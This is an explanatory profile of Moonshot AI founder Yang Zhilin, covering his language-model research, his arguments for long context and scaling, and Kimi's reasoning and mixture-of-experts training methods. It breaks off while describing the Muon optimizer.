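# Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI: His Research and His Views on AGI, Scaling, Long Context and Safety

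## Language-model research before Moonshot, 2011 to 2022

Yang Zhilin (born 1992) is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur. He is the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and the models that run it. Before founding Moonshot in 2023, he was a researcher and a lead author of Transformer-XL and XLNet, two language models from 2019. His views matter now because he has made definite claims about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and he runs a company that can act on them. Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026, drew attention to him well outside China. That month, *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) described his earlier decision to move back to China as the talk of the technology world.

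Yang entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 to study thermal engineering, then switched to computer science and worked under Tang Jie, who later co-founded the AI company Z.ai. In 2015 he began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, and he interned at Google and Facebook before finishing it in 2019. While still a student he co-founded Recurrent AI, which made AI tools for sales teams. After his doctorate he turned down other openings and returned to China to work at the company. Some of its investors later took him to arbitration over his departure. He also held a post at Tsinghua, worked with Huawei on an early version of its PanGu model in 2020, and in 2021 led a team on Wu Dao, a large model at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

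### Language models in brief

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and its usual task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, how likely is each possible next one? After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

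$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Most language models today use the Transformer, a network design from 2017 whose central operation is attention. To process a token, the network scores every earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information it holds about those tokens. This lets the network draw directly on a name when it processes a pronoun 300 words later. The network stacks several layers of attention, each working on the output of the one below. The store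 of past information grows with the text, and *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that an unlimited store is infeasible for very long sequences. Designers therefore set a context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

Training usually has two stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, trains the model on a huge body of text, usually to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with correct answers, to change how it behaves. A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls regularly as computation, data and parameters grow. For example, if ten times the computation cuts the error by a tenth, another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about a tenth. Researchers can therefore use a small training run to forecast the error of a large one.

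Yang narrowed his research to language models in 2017, when their main use, as he recalled in a February 2024 interview, was to rank candidate transcripts in speech recognition. He thought language models were a very important problem at the time, and later came to see them as "the only important problem".

### The softmax bottleneck

His first notable result in the area concerned the last step of the network. At that point a model has boiled the context $c$ down to a vector $h_c$ of $d$ numbers, and it holds another vector $w_x$ of the same length for every word $x$ in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the word's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

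$$P(x\mid c)=\frac{\exp(h_c^\top w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_c^\top w_{x'})}$$

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, showed that this step limits what the model can express. The true log-probabilities in a language can be written as a table with a row for every context and a column for every word. The model has to reproduce that table, up to a constant added to each row, by multiplying its context vectors with its word vectors. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, and the rank of such a product cannot exceed $d$. With $d=2$, every row of scores is a blend of the same two patterns, whatever the earlier layers compute. If $d$ is smaller than the rank of the true table minus one, the model always gives wrong probabilities for at least one context.

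In practice $d$ was a few hundred and the vocabulary around 100,000 words, so the gap could be very large. Whether it really is depends on how complicated language is, and here Yang and colleagues had a hypothesis and no proof. They pointed out that "north" often precedes "Korea" in a news article on international politics and rarely does in a textbook on American history, and argued that dependence of this kind should need many independent patterns. Simply making the vectors longer adds an enormous number of parameters and invites overfitting. They instead let the model compute $K$ separate softmax distributions and average them, with weights $\pi_{c,k}$ that depend on the context:

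$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{c,k}\,\frac{\exp(h_{c,k}^\top w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_{c,k}^\top w_{x'})}$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not a linear function of the vectors, so the rank limit no longer applies. The averaging has to come after the softmax, because averaging the context vectors first would produce a single vector, and the limit would still apply.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard test set, the Mixture of Softmaxes lowered the best perplexity from 51.1 to 47.69 with slightly fewer parameters than the previous best model. It reached 40.68 on WikiText-2, and on the much larger One Billion Word set its perplexity was more than 5.6 points lower than that of a comparable baseline. Yang and his fellow student Zihang Dai contributed equally and rolled dice to decide the order of their names. They reversed the order on their next major paper and returned to the original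 order on a later one.

### Transformer-XL

The next paper, *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019), addressed the context window. Researchers usually trained Transformers on long text by cutting it into segments of a few hundred characters and treating each one separately. The model therefore could not use anything from before a segment to make predictions within it, and it had to predict the first tokens of every segment with almost no context. Dai, Yang and colleagues called this second problem context fragmentation. Testing was also wasteful, because the standard procedure gave every prediction a full window by moving the window along one token at a time and recomputing everything in it.

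Each layer of a Transformer produces a vector for each token, called its hidden state. Transformer-XL caches these states when it finishes a segment of text. In the next segment, every layer can attend to the cached states from the layer below as well as to the current ones. The cached states stay fixed, so training on the new segment does not propagate back through the old one.

If segments A, B and C are each four tokens long, A holds tokens 1 to 4, B holds 5 to 8 and C holds 9 to 12. In the first layer, the tokens of C draw on B's raw word vectors. In the second layer, they draw on B's first-layer states, which already contain information from A. So two layers reach eight tokens back from the start of C, three layers reach twelve, and $N$ layers with segments of length $L$ reach about $N\times L$. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also gives the context gained as the number of layers times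 the length of the cache. In the old design, extra layers did not extend the reach, because every layer stopped at the same segment boundary.

Reusing cached segments also requires a change to how the model tracks token order. A Transformer normally labels each token with its position in the segment. *Transformer-XL*, a Google blog post with the same name as the paper (Yang and Le, 2019), gives an example in which joining a cached segment to a new one produces the labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the model cannot tell the third token of one segment from the third token of the other. Transformer-XL instead records only the distance between two tokens and uses it to compute the attention score in every layer. The score has four parts: how well the two tokens match in content, how relevant that distance is to the current token, a general bias towards certain words, and a general bias towards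 certain distances. The distance codes follow a fixed formula instead of being learned individually, which allowed a model trained with a short memory to use one several times longer at test time.

The product $N\times L$ is only a ceiling, because a model may not use every token it can reach. The largest character-level model in the paper had 24 layers and an attention length of 784 characters in training, which puts its ceiling near 19,000 characters. To estimate how much context models used, Dai and colleagues measured the span beyond which more context stopped helping noticeably on the hardest tenth of predictions. A word-level Transformer-XL with 151 million parameters used about 900 words, against 500 for the best recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. A smaller Transformer-XL used 700, against 128 for a standard Transformer of the same size. The paper's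 headline figures of 80% and 450% come from these two comparisons. Dai and colleagues devised the measure themselves, so I put more weight on their tests of removing or replacing parts of the smaller model. Its span fell from 700 words to 300 without the cache, and to 400 with an earlier kind of relative position code.

In testing, the standard model took 363 times as long per token as Transformer-XL at an attention length of 800, and 1,874 times as long at 3,800. Much of that gap reflects how wasteful the old test procedure was. On WikiText-103, a set of 28,000 Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from the previous best of 20.5 to 18.3. Not all of Transformer-XL's improvement came from longer memory. One Billion Word consists of shuffled sentences, so distant context is useless there, but the cache still lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2 by fixing fragmentation. Dai and colleagues published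 the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Florence in July 2019.

### XLNet and the reply from RoBERTa

By then the leading model was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. Google trained it to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Its designers hid about 15% of the tokens in a passage, mostly by replacing them with a mask symbol. Using the words on both sides suits tasks such as answering questions about a text, where the words after a given point matter as much as the words before it.

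*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) identified two flaws in BERT's training method. The mask symbol never occurs in the real text that the model meets in fine-tuning, and BERT predicts the hidden tokens independently of one another. In the paper's example, the first two words of "New York is a city" are hidden. BERT learns to predict "New" and "York" separately from "is a city", but learns nothing there about "York" following "New".

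XLNet goes back to predicting one token at a time, and gets context from both sides by varying the order in which it predicts them. A sentence of five tokens has 120 possible orders. A passage of $T$ tokens has $T!=1\times 2\times\dots\times T$ of them. For each training passage the procedure draws one order $z$ at random, so that in the long run training maximises the average over all orders:

$$\frac{1}{T!}\sum_{z}\Big(\log P(x_{z_1})+\log P(x_{z_2}\mid x_{z_1})+\dots+\log P(x_{z_T}\mid x_{z_1},\dots,x_{z_{T-1}})\Big)$$

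Here $z_1$ is the first position in the chosen order, $z_2$ the second, and so on, so the model predicts each token from the ones before it in that order. If the order is "is, a, city, New, York", the model predicts "York" with "New" already known. The words keep their true positions in the sentence. Over many random orders, the model predicts every token from every mix of left and right neighbours, without a mask symbol.

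An ordinary Transformer would make the same prediction for two different empty positions if the known words were the same, so XLNet adds a second set of vectors that encode the target's position but not its content. Learning from random orders was also slow, so the largest XLNet model was trained to predict only about the last sixth of the words in each order. XLNet also uses Transformer-XL's cache and relative position encodings, which is where its name comes from.

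The large XLNet, trained on the same data as BERT with nearly the same recipe, scored higher on all eleven measures in the main comparison. On RACE, a reading test from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, it scored 77.4 to BERT's 75.1. Some of the improvement came from the Transformer-XL base rather than the new permutation objective. In a test on smaller models, moving BERT's objective onto that base raised the score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering set, from 76.3 to 79.6. Switching to the permutation objective raised it to about 81.

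The full XLNet was trained on far more text, about 33 billion subword tokens, using 512 of Google's TPU chips for five and a half days. A month after it appeared, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, asked how much of the recent progress came from new methods. The team, mostly at Facebook, kept BERT's masking objective, trained for longer on ten times as much text with bigger batches, and dropped a secondary objective that did not help. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Their version scored 88.5 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.4 for XLNet.

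Liu and colleagues acknowledged that XLNet might also improve with more tuning. In a later version of the XLNet paper, Yang and colleagues reused RoBERTa's settings, and XLNet scored higher than RoBERTa on most tests, including RACE (85.4 against 83.2), though slightly lower on a couple of the small GLUE tasks. The permutation objective therefore probably helped, but it added only two or three points on RACE, while more data and longer training raised XLNet's score by about eight.

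### Other work, and the lesson from Google

Over the decade, Yang's other papers moved from special-purpose methods towards general language models. At Carnegie Mellon he worked on learning from few labelled examples, first with Planetoid, a method for data linked in a graph, and then in a paper arguing that a deliberately "bad" image generator can make a better classifier. HotpotQA (2018), whose co-authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, is a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Back in Beijing, Yang joined Tang Jie's group to work on P-tuning and on GLM, a model that learns by regenerating blanked-out stretches of text. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes P-tuning, which replaces the wording of the prompt with vectors that training can adjust. With this method, GPT models matched BERT models of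 similar size, despite a common belief that GPT-style models, trained on next-token prediction, were poor at understanding language.

*NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining* (Yao, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), with Yang as the senior author, instead proposed skipping general pretraining altogether. Its method, TLM, uses a task's labelled examples as search queries to pull a small relevant subset out of a large corpus, then trains a new model on both together. Yao and colleagues compared this to a student cramming for an exam from a few chapters. On eight classification tasks, TLM matched or slightly beat RoBERTa after training on 8 graphics processors for 42 hours, whereas RoBERTa had needed about 1,000 for a day. However, each new task needs a new model. Yao and colleagues wrote that TLM trades generality for efficiency, and that someone with 1,000 tasks to solve might still prefer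 pretraining.

Yang's later account of his own development is therefore a bit too neat. In the February 2024 interview he said that he had learned the most at Google, where he began work on Transformer language models at the end of 2018. He learned there to stop "carving details", his phrase for polishing small parts of a problem while missing the main direction. He described researchers who look for ways to lower perplexity on a data set of one or two million tokens, some of them with very strange architectures. The Penn Treebank, on which he and Dai set their record in 2017, has about one million training tokens.

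He says he looks instead for a framework that is general, so that every problem fits into it, and scalable, so that it keeps improving with more computation. If scale will solve a problem, he would rather not invent an algorithm for it, and he thinks a new algorithm is most valuable when it makes scaling work better. Transformer-XL does well by that standard, since it greatly reduced the computation needed to use long context. XLNet does less well, and RoBERTa's results against it come close to demonstrating that scale can make a new algorithm unnecessary. TLM, which came two years after he left Google, gave up the generality he now puts first. Yang thought Google had the right idea but no way of organising around it, because five people would pursue their version in one place and five in another, with nobody directing the effort from the top.

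## Long context as the road to AGI, 2023 to 2024

Yang was in the United States when ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, captured Silicon Valley's attention. One night he estimated the cost of training a large model and serving its users, and concluded that he needed at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because hardly anyone would have believed it possible. He founded Moonshot AI on 1 March 2023 with three fellow Tsinghua alumni. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) names them as Zhang Yutao, Wu Yuxin and Zhou Xinyu, Yang's former bandmate. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album released exactly 50 years earlier. The first investors put in $60 million at a valuation of $300 million. By the end of 2023 Moonshot had raised nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million), and in February 2024 Alibaba led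 a round of more than $1 billion that valued the company at about $2.5 billion.

In October 2023, Moonshot launched Kimi, a chatbot that carries Yang's English name. It accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at once, about the length of a novel. Yang had settled on long context when the company was founded, and he explained why in two long interviews in February 2024, one with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, and the other with Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News.

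### The case for long context

Yang thinks a large model is a new kind of computer and the context window is its memory. The first computers had very little memory and later ones had several orders of magnitude more, so he expects context windows to grow similarly. A user's instruction might be ten words long today and a million words later. With a long enough window, a user could put in everything on a hard drive, and the model would act on all of it. The model might not need a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because it could take in raw bytes or pixels.

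Yang described the history of the field as a long increase in context length. By his figures, word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, used a context of about five words. Recurrent networks reached about 20, and an improved version, the LSTM, reached several dozen. Transformers reached several thousand, and by early 2024 the best systems could take hundreds of thousands. He suggested that context length has its own Moore's law, growing exponentially.

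The trend is real, though his numbers make it look neater than it was. His own Transformer-XL paper reported about 500 words of usable context for the best recurrent network. Each new design also came with far more data and computation, so we can't tell from the history how much of the progress came from longer context.

Yang considers personalisation the core value of AI products. Companies can fine-tune a model to suit one customer, but he expects fine-tuning to disappear in the long run. If a model follows instructions well and stays consistent over a long context, it can keep a user's whole conversation history in memory, including their preferences and corrections. ChatGPT at the time gave much the same answer to the same prompt on any day, which he took as a sign that OpenAI had not seen the opportunity.

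He therefore told Overseas Unicorn that "every problem is essentially a long-context problem", and that with a context of a billion tokens, today's problems would no longer be problems. A billion tokens is about 1,300 copies of *War and Peace*. Moonshot's 2026 model Kimi K3 has a context window of one million tokens, a thousandth of that, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

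The premises give good reasons to think that a longer context is useful, and perhaps that AGI needs one, but they don't support the much stronger conclusion that it would be enough. A hard theorem can be stated in one line, and a model that can't prove it won't obviously do better with more text in its context.

### Prediction as compression

Yang's confidence also rests on a view of what next-token prediction is. He regards it as lossless compression, and the link is exact. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model. The sender can encode each token using the model's probabilities, so that likely tokens get short codes, and the receiver can reverse the process and recover the text perfectly. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ costs about

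$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits.}$$

Yang's example is the question "What is the capital of China?", where a good model gives over 99% probability to the first character of "Beijing". At 99%, encoding that character takes 0.0145 bits. If a model gave 1,000 characters equal probability, encoding one of them would take almost 10 bits. Standard training minimises the total number of bits over a text, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to about 4.3 bits per token.

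Even a perfect model needs some bits to encode details it can't predict. If a glass in a picture is as likely to be red as green, encoding its colour takes one bit. Yang says a model should learn what is regular, such as the shape of the glass, and leave the colour to probability. In an arithmetic sequence, by contrast, the first two numbers determine all the others, so a perfect model needs almost no further bits.

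But "lossless" has two meanings here. In coding, it means that the receiver can recover the text exactly, which is possible even with a poor model if the code is longer. In Yang's phrase "lossless long context", it means that the model can still find and use any detail in its input. A model that compresses text well on average may still fail to retrieve a clause on page 300 of a contract.

Yang used the compression view to answer Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Just after OpenAI showed its video model Sora, LeCun said that learning about the world by generating pixels was wasteful and doomed to fail. He argued that generation works for text because text consists of a finite set of symbols, whereas images are continuous and high-dimensional, which makes uncertainty about them intractable. Yang saw no fundamental difference between the two. He argued that video models compress the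 raw world, while text models compress human behaviour, which has already passed through a brain. He expected AI to need both, and he doubted that a model unable to generate could compress well.

I don't think this fully answers LeCun. Yang shows that the two kinds of model have the same objective, but LeCun objects to what that objective requires a model to learn from video. Code length counts every bit equally, including the bits that describe the flicker of leaves behind a car, and an agent driving the car needs very few of those. Yang comes close to conceding this in his remark about the glass. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to combine video generation and language in one model.

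### Three layers and some dates

In the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang divided AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is scaling plus next-token prediction, which every company shares and where OpenAI was ahead. The middle layer has two unsolved problems: how to represent everything, from a book to a 3D world, in one general form, and how to let AI improve itself once human data runs short. He compared a model to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and wanted to unplug the data cable. The top layer contains abilities such as planning, agents and long context, which he expected to follow from progress on those two problems.

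That is an odd place for long context, because he told Zhang Xiaojun that it was very fundamental and that a general world model needs it, which would put it underneath the second layer. Both accounts could be partly right, but they would lead to different research programmes. If long context follows from a better general architecture, a company should work on the architecture first.

Zhang also asked how likely the scaling law was to ultimately fail. "About 0", Yang said. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because he uses the term for almost anything that improves with more resources. He told Overseas Unicorn that alignment (here, training a model to behave as intended) has a scaling law, that data from users has another, and that scaling with the right data will solve hallucination, in which models make things up. His view may be a good guide for running a laboratory, but it is hard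 to imagine what evidence would count against it, because if one kind of scaling stalls, he can point to another.

His dated forecasts are easier to check:

- A unified world model, and AI that improves continuously without human data: two to three years, possibly sooner, so by early 2027.
- "Some degree of AGI", able to do many of the things people do today and perhaps do them better: three years.
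- Most of a model's computation spent on data that the model itself generated: 2025 or 2026. By 2026, developers might spend ten times as much on running models to produce such data as on training them.
- Models trained with $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations: within a year. He was "quite confident" of this one, though on the usual estimate Moonshot's own Kimi K2 was still short of it by a factor of about 30 in July 2025.

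### The cost of a long memory

The comparison with computer memory has a literal side. A Transformer stores two vectors for each token in each layer: a key, which later tokens use to score its relevance, and a value, which holds the information they draw on. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mooncake*, a paper on the system that runs Kimi, give a formula for its size. For $n$ tokens,

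$$\text{bytes}=n\times l\times\frac{2d}{g}\times s$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the model's vectors, $g$ the saving from letting several attention heads share the same keys and values, and $s$ the bytes per number. Moonshot kept Kimi's design private at the time, so they use Meta's LLaMA3-70B as a stand-in, with $l=80$, $d=8192$, $g=8$ and $s=2$. That comes to 327,680 bytes per token. An input of 200,000 tokens therefore needs about 65.5 GB, most of an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU), for a single conversation. The model's parameters take another 140 GB. A server with eight such GPUs could hold about seven of these conversations at once. At a billion tokens, the cache alone would fill 4,096 GPUs.

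Reading the input also takes a lot of computation, because attention compares every token with every earlier one. By the same paper's formula, the eight GPUs running at their theoretical peak would need about 50 seconds to read 200,000 tokens, compared with half a second for 8,590. Reading a text 23 times as long therefore takes about 106 times as much computation.

Mooncake eases these demands in two main ways. First, it runs the two stages of answering on different machines. Prefill reads the whole input in parallel and needs a lot of computation, while decoding writes the answer one token at a time and needs a lot of memory. Second, it pools the GPU servers' spare ordinary memory and solid-state drives into one large store for KV caches. When a user asks a second question about the same report, a scheduler finds the cache from the first question and sends it to a prefill machine, which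 then processes only the new text. For a shared opening of 8,192 tokens on the older of Moonshot's two kinds of server, copying the cache is faster than recomputing it if the network carries at least 6 GB per second, and the servers' links could in principle carry far more.

With this system, Kimi handled 115% more requests on the older GPUs and 107% more on newer ones than with the previous system, and it processed over 100 billion tokens a day. But reuse helps only when a new request begins with the same text as an old one, and a decoding machine still has to hold the full cache in GPU memory. In an earlier report on the system, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) described a service so overloaded that it had to predict which requests it couldn't finish and reject them early. They also published the lengths of 23,608 requests from one hour of Kimi's traffic. The average input was 8,590 tokens,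 which is long for a chatbot but only about 4% of 200,000.

### Accuracy on long inputs

Yang told Zhang that a window of millions or billions of tokens means little unless the model can reason, stay faithful to the original and follow instructions across it. Models in 2026 still fell far short of that standard.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All were less accurate on the longer inputs. Most also fabricated more often, for example by answering questions about things that don't appear in the documents. The fabrication rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese model, and from 42% to 54% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found a similar decline in agents. Most models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, completed over 70% of tasks when the description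 of their environment was 8,000 tokens long, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. At the longer settings, the leading closed models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative results for Yang's argument because it tests different uses of context separately. Leading models had almost solved recall, where the answer is somewhere in the text, even at 512,000 tokens. They did much worse at state tracking, such as working out where a ball ends up after a long series of cup swaps, and on some of these tasks they often did no better than a naive guess. This was a strict test, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, which would have made the cup-swapping problem trivial. The third skill was pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of that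 player's games. Scores sometimes rose at moderate lengths and then fell, although longer records ought to make the task easier. By 128,000 tokens, selected models had lost up to 80% of their short-input performance on state tracking or pattern learning.

Yang's plan to replace fine-tuning requires pattern learning. A personal assistant has to infer from years of messages how a user would want a new email written, not just find the message in which the user mentioned disliking long emails. The models had come close to the "lossless" part of his goal, at least for looking things up, but they still lagged in the pattern learning that would make a long history valuable.

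Summaries and file search offer a cheaper alternative to the long window. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had agents stop whenever their context reached a limit, often between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens, write a summary of their progress and continue from the summary alone. They stored long documents as files that the agent could search. On six sets of long tasks, accuracy ranged from about four points below to six points above the result with the full history. With documents, it was nearly always as good or better, sometimes by 30 points or more. Serving Kimi K2.6 with a window of 256,000 tokens cost 5.6 times as much per generated token as serving it with 16,000.

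Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from long context, and summaries do lose information. An agent that has condensed a thousand coin tosses can't give the result of the 412th unless it kept a record. Even so, their method is much closer to how a computer works, loading what it needs from a large, slow disk into a small, fast memory. Yang's analogy supports giving models access to a user's whole hard drive, but it doesn't show that all of it should be in the context window at once.

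### Growth and critics in 2024

In March 2024 Moonshot raised Kimi's limit tenfold, to two million characters. Xu Xinran, its vice-president of engineering, said in a statement that exponentially larger windows would "help unleash users' imagination", according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba-backed Moonshot AI claims breakthrough in expanded Chinese-character prompt for Kimi chatbot*. In the stand-in model above, two million tokens would need a 655 GB cache, more than all the memory on an eight-GPU server. Users arrived faster than Moonshot could serve them. Kimi went down for two days from 21 March, and the company apologised. Meanwhile, investors bid up the shares of listed Chinese companies they associated with Kimi.

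Moonshot also advertised heavily, notably on the video site Bilibili, so it is hard to tell how much of Kimi's growth came from long context. By November Kimi had over 36 million monthly users. Yang then called retention the company's most important task and said he would never be satisfied with it. In one ranking of Chinese AI apps by monthly users, Kimi was third in August 2024 and seventh in June 2025.

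Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of the venture firm GSR Ventures, thought the whole approach was wrong and invested only in applications. He thought the hard part was finding a product people want, and that money didn't help, because if ten people can't find one, a hundred won't either. He also thought applications built on Meta's freely available LLaMA could already replace some workers after two or three months of training. Yang replied that many companies had built customer-service and dialogue systems this way, and that general models had then made their work worthless. He made an exception for simple, immediately useful products such as copywriting tools, but said that anyone who worked only on applications "might be crushed in a year".

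Moonshot had developed two apps for users abroad, Ohai for role-playing chat and Noisee for generating music videos. When reports of a push into the American market appeared in June 2024, however, it denied having plans for overseas products. Neither app grew as hoped. Moonshot stopped investing in them, and several people who had worked on them left to start companies. Yang said in November that he had decided around February or March to narrow the business, partly because expanding a team too far kills innovation. With three businesses, he said, Moonshot would have been imitating the large technology companies without any of their advantages.

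The same month, Chinese media reported an arbitration case in Hong Kong against Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's chief technology officer, who had worked with him at Recurrent AI. Five of Recurrent AI's seven investors, including Zhu's GSR Ventures, reportedly brought the case. Some observers thought they wanted a larger share of Moonshot, which was now worth far more than they had expected. The parties reportedly settled, with no material effect on Moonshot's operations.

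## Reasoning, agents and efficient scaling, late 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the successful ones. Yang discussed o1 a week later on a panel at an Alibaba conference, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*. He said people had worried about how to keep scaling once the best text on the internet ran out, and that o1 did much to solve this problem. But he thought o1's progress looked less certain than that of GPT-4, which had improved predictably as computation grew.

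Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-generation company Shengshu, pointed out two difficulties on the same panel. Grading every step of the reasoning during training requires expensive labeling by experts. People also disagree about what makes a good story, whereas a proof or a program is usually right or wrong. Moonshot had to deal with both problems over the next year.

In November 2024 Moonshot announced k0-math, its first reasoning model. In the company's own tests, k0-math beat o1-mini and o1-preview on Chinese exams, and reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's score on two sets of harder competition problems. It also produced unnecessarily long reasoning for easy questions. For 1 + 1, it treated the question as a possible trick and checked the sum with apples and then with hours before answering 2.

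At the launch, Yang said pretraining had room for another half to one generation of models (KrASIA, *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*). He expected the leading companies to use that up in 2025, with reinforcement learning coming next. High-quality data had become scarce, so more computing power might no longer solve the problem directly. Nine months earlier, he had put the chance of the scaling law failing at about zero. He still called the new approach scaling, but his focus had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

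### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot released k1.5 on 20 January 2025. The method in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) is simpler than many researchers had expected a copy of o1 to be. For each problem, the current model writes $K$ complete solutions $y_1,\dots,y_K$, and a checker gives each a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Moonshot kept the method for its next large model, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises, averaged over problems:

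$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(A_i-\tau\,\ell_i\right)^2,\qquad A_i=r_i-\bar r,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $y_i$, and $A_i$ is that reward minus the average reward $\bar r$ of the $K$ solutions. The model gave $y_i$ probability $p_{\text{old}}$ when it generated the solution and gives it $p_{\text{new}}$ now, so $\ell_i$ measures how much that probability has changed. The constant $\tau$ limits how much the model changes in one round.

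If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The squared terms shrink as the right solutions become more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so Moonshot selected problems of moderate difficulty.

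Nobody has to grade the steps, which avoids Zhu's first difficulty. The k1.5 team also preferred this because a model should learn to notice and recover from wrong turns, and penalizing them would discourage it from exploring.

Rewarding only the answer does tend to make solutions longer and longer. Moonshot therefore added a length term, comparing each solution with the others for the same problem:

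$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{\text{length}_i-\text{shortest}}{\text{longest}-\text{shortest}}$$

A right solution receives $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest solution to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong solution receives $\lambda_i$ only when it is negative, so short wrong solutions get no bonus. The term slowed learning early on, so the team phased it in gradually.

Yang had wanted a large context window to hold the user's files and history. With k1.5, the model's own reasoning also filled much of it. Earlier systems often searched for solutions with a separate program that explored a tree of possible steps. The k1.5 team argued that a model can do much the same search in its own text by trying an idea, judging it and going back, so the size of the window limits how much it can search. They extended the window to 128,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and scores kept rising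 as solutions grew longer. To stop one very long attempt from holding up all the machines, they capped how much of a solution the model wrote in one round, saved the unfinished solution and resumed it in the next.

k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 74.4% for o1, a difference of about one problem in thirty. It scored 96.2% on MATH-500, a more general set of problems, and reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

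### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory funded by a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on the same day. R1 scored slightly higher on both mathematics tests (79.8% and 97.3%), and anyone could download it. DeepSeek's chatbot soon passed Kimi in users without the advertising that Moonshot had paid for. In February 2025 Chinese media reported that Moonshot was sharply cutting its advertising.

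Moonshot then focused on a stronger base model, and borrowed from DeepSeek to build it. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a similar architecture to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, with the same number of layers and the same compressed form of attention. Moonshot also released K2's weights, as DeepSeek had done. DeepSeek probably sped up this change more than it started it, since Yang had already narrowed the business in early 2024 and named reinforcement learning as the next step that November.

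### Kimi K2 and token efficiency

K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 384 small networks, called experts. A router chooses eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. In Moonshot's smaller experiments, models with 48 times as many experts as each token uses needed 1.69 times less computation to reach the same loss (prediction error) than models with eight times as many.

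Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its researchers reasoned that if good human text is running out, a company has to learn more from each token, and they called this token efficiency. Their largest gain came from the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch of errors into changes in the model's parameters. Most laboratories used AdamW, which sizes the change to each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a whole matrix $W$:

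$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\left(O_t+\lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

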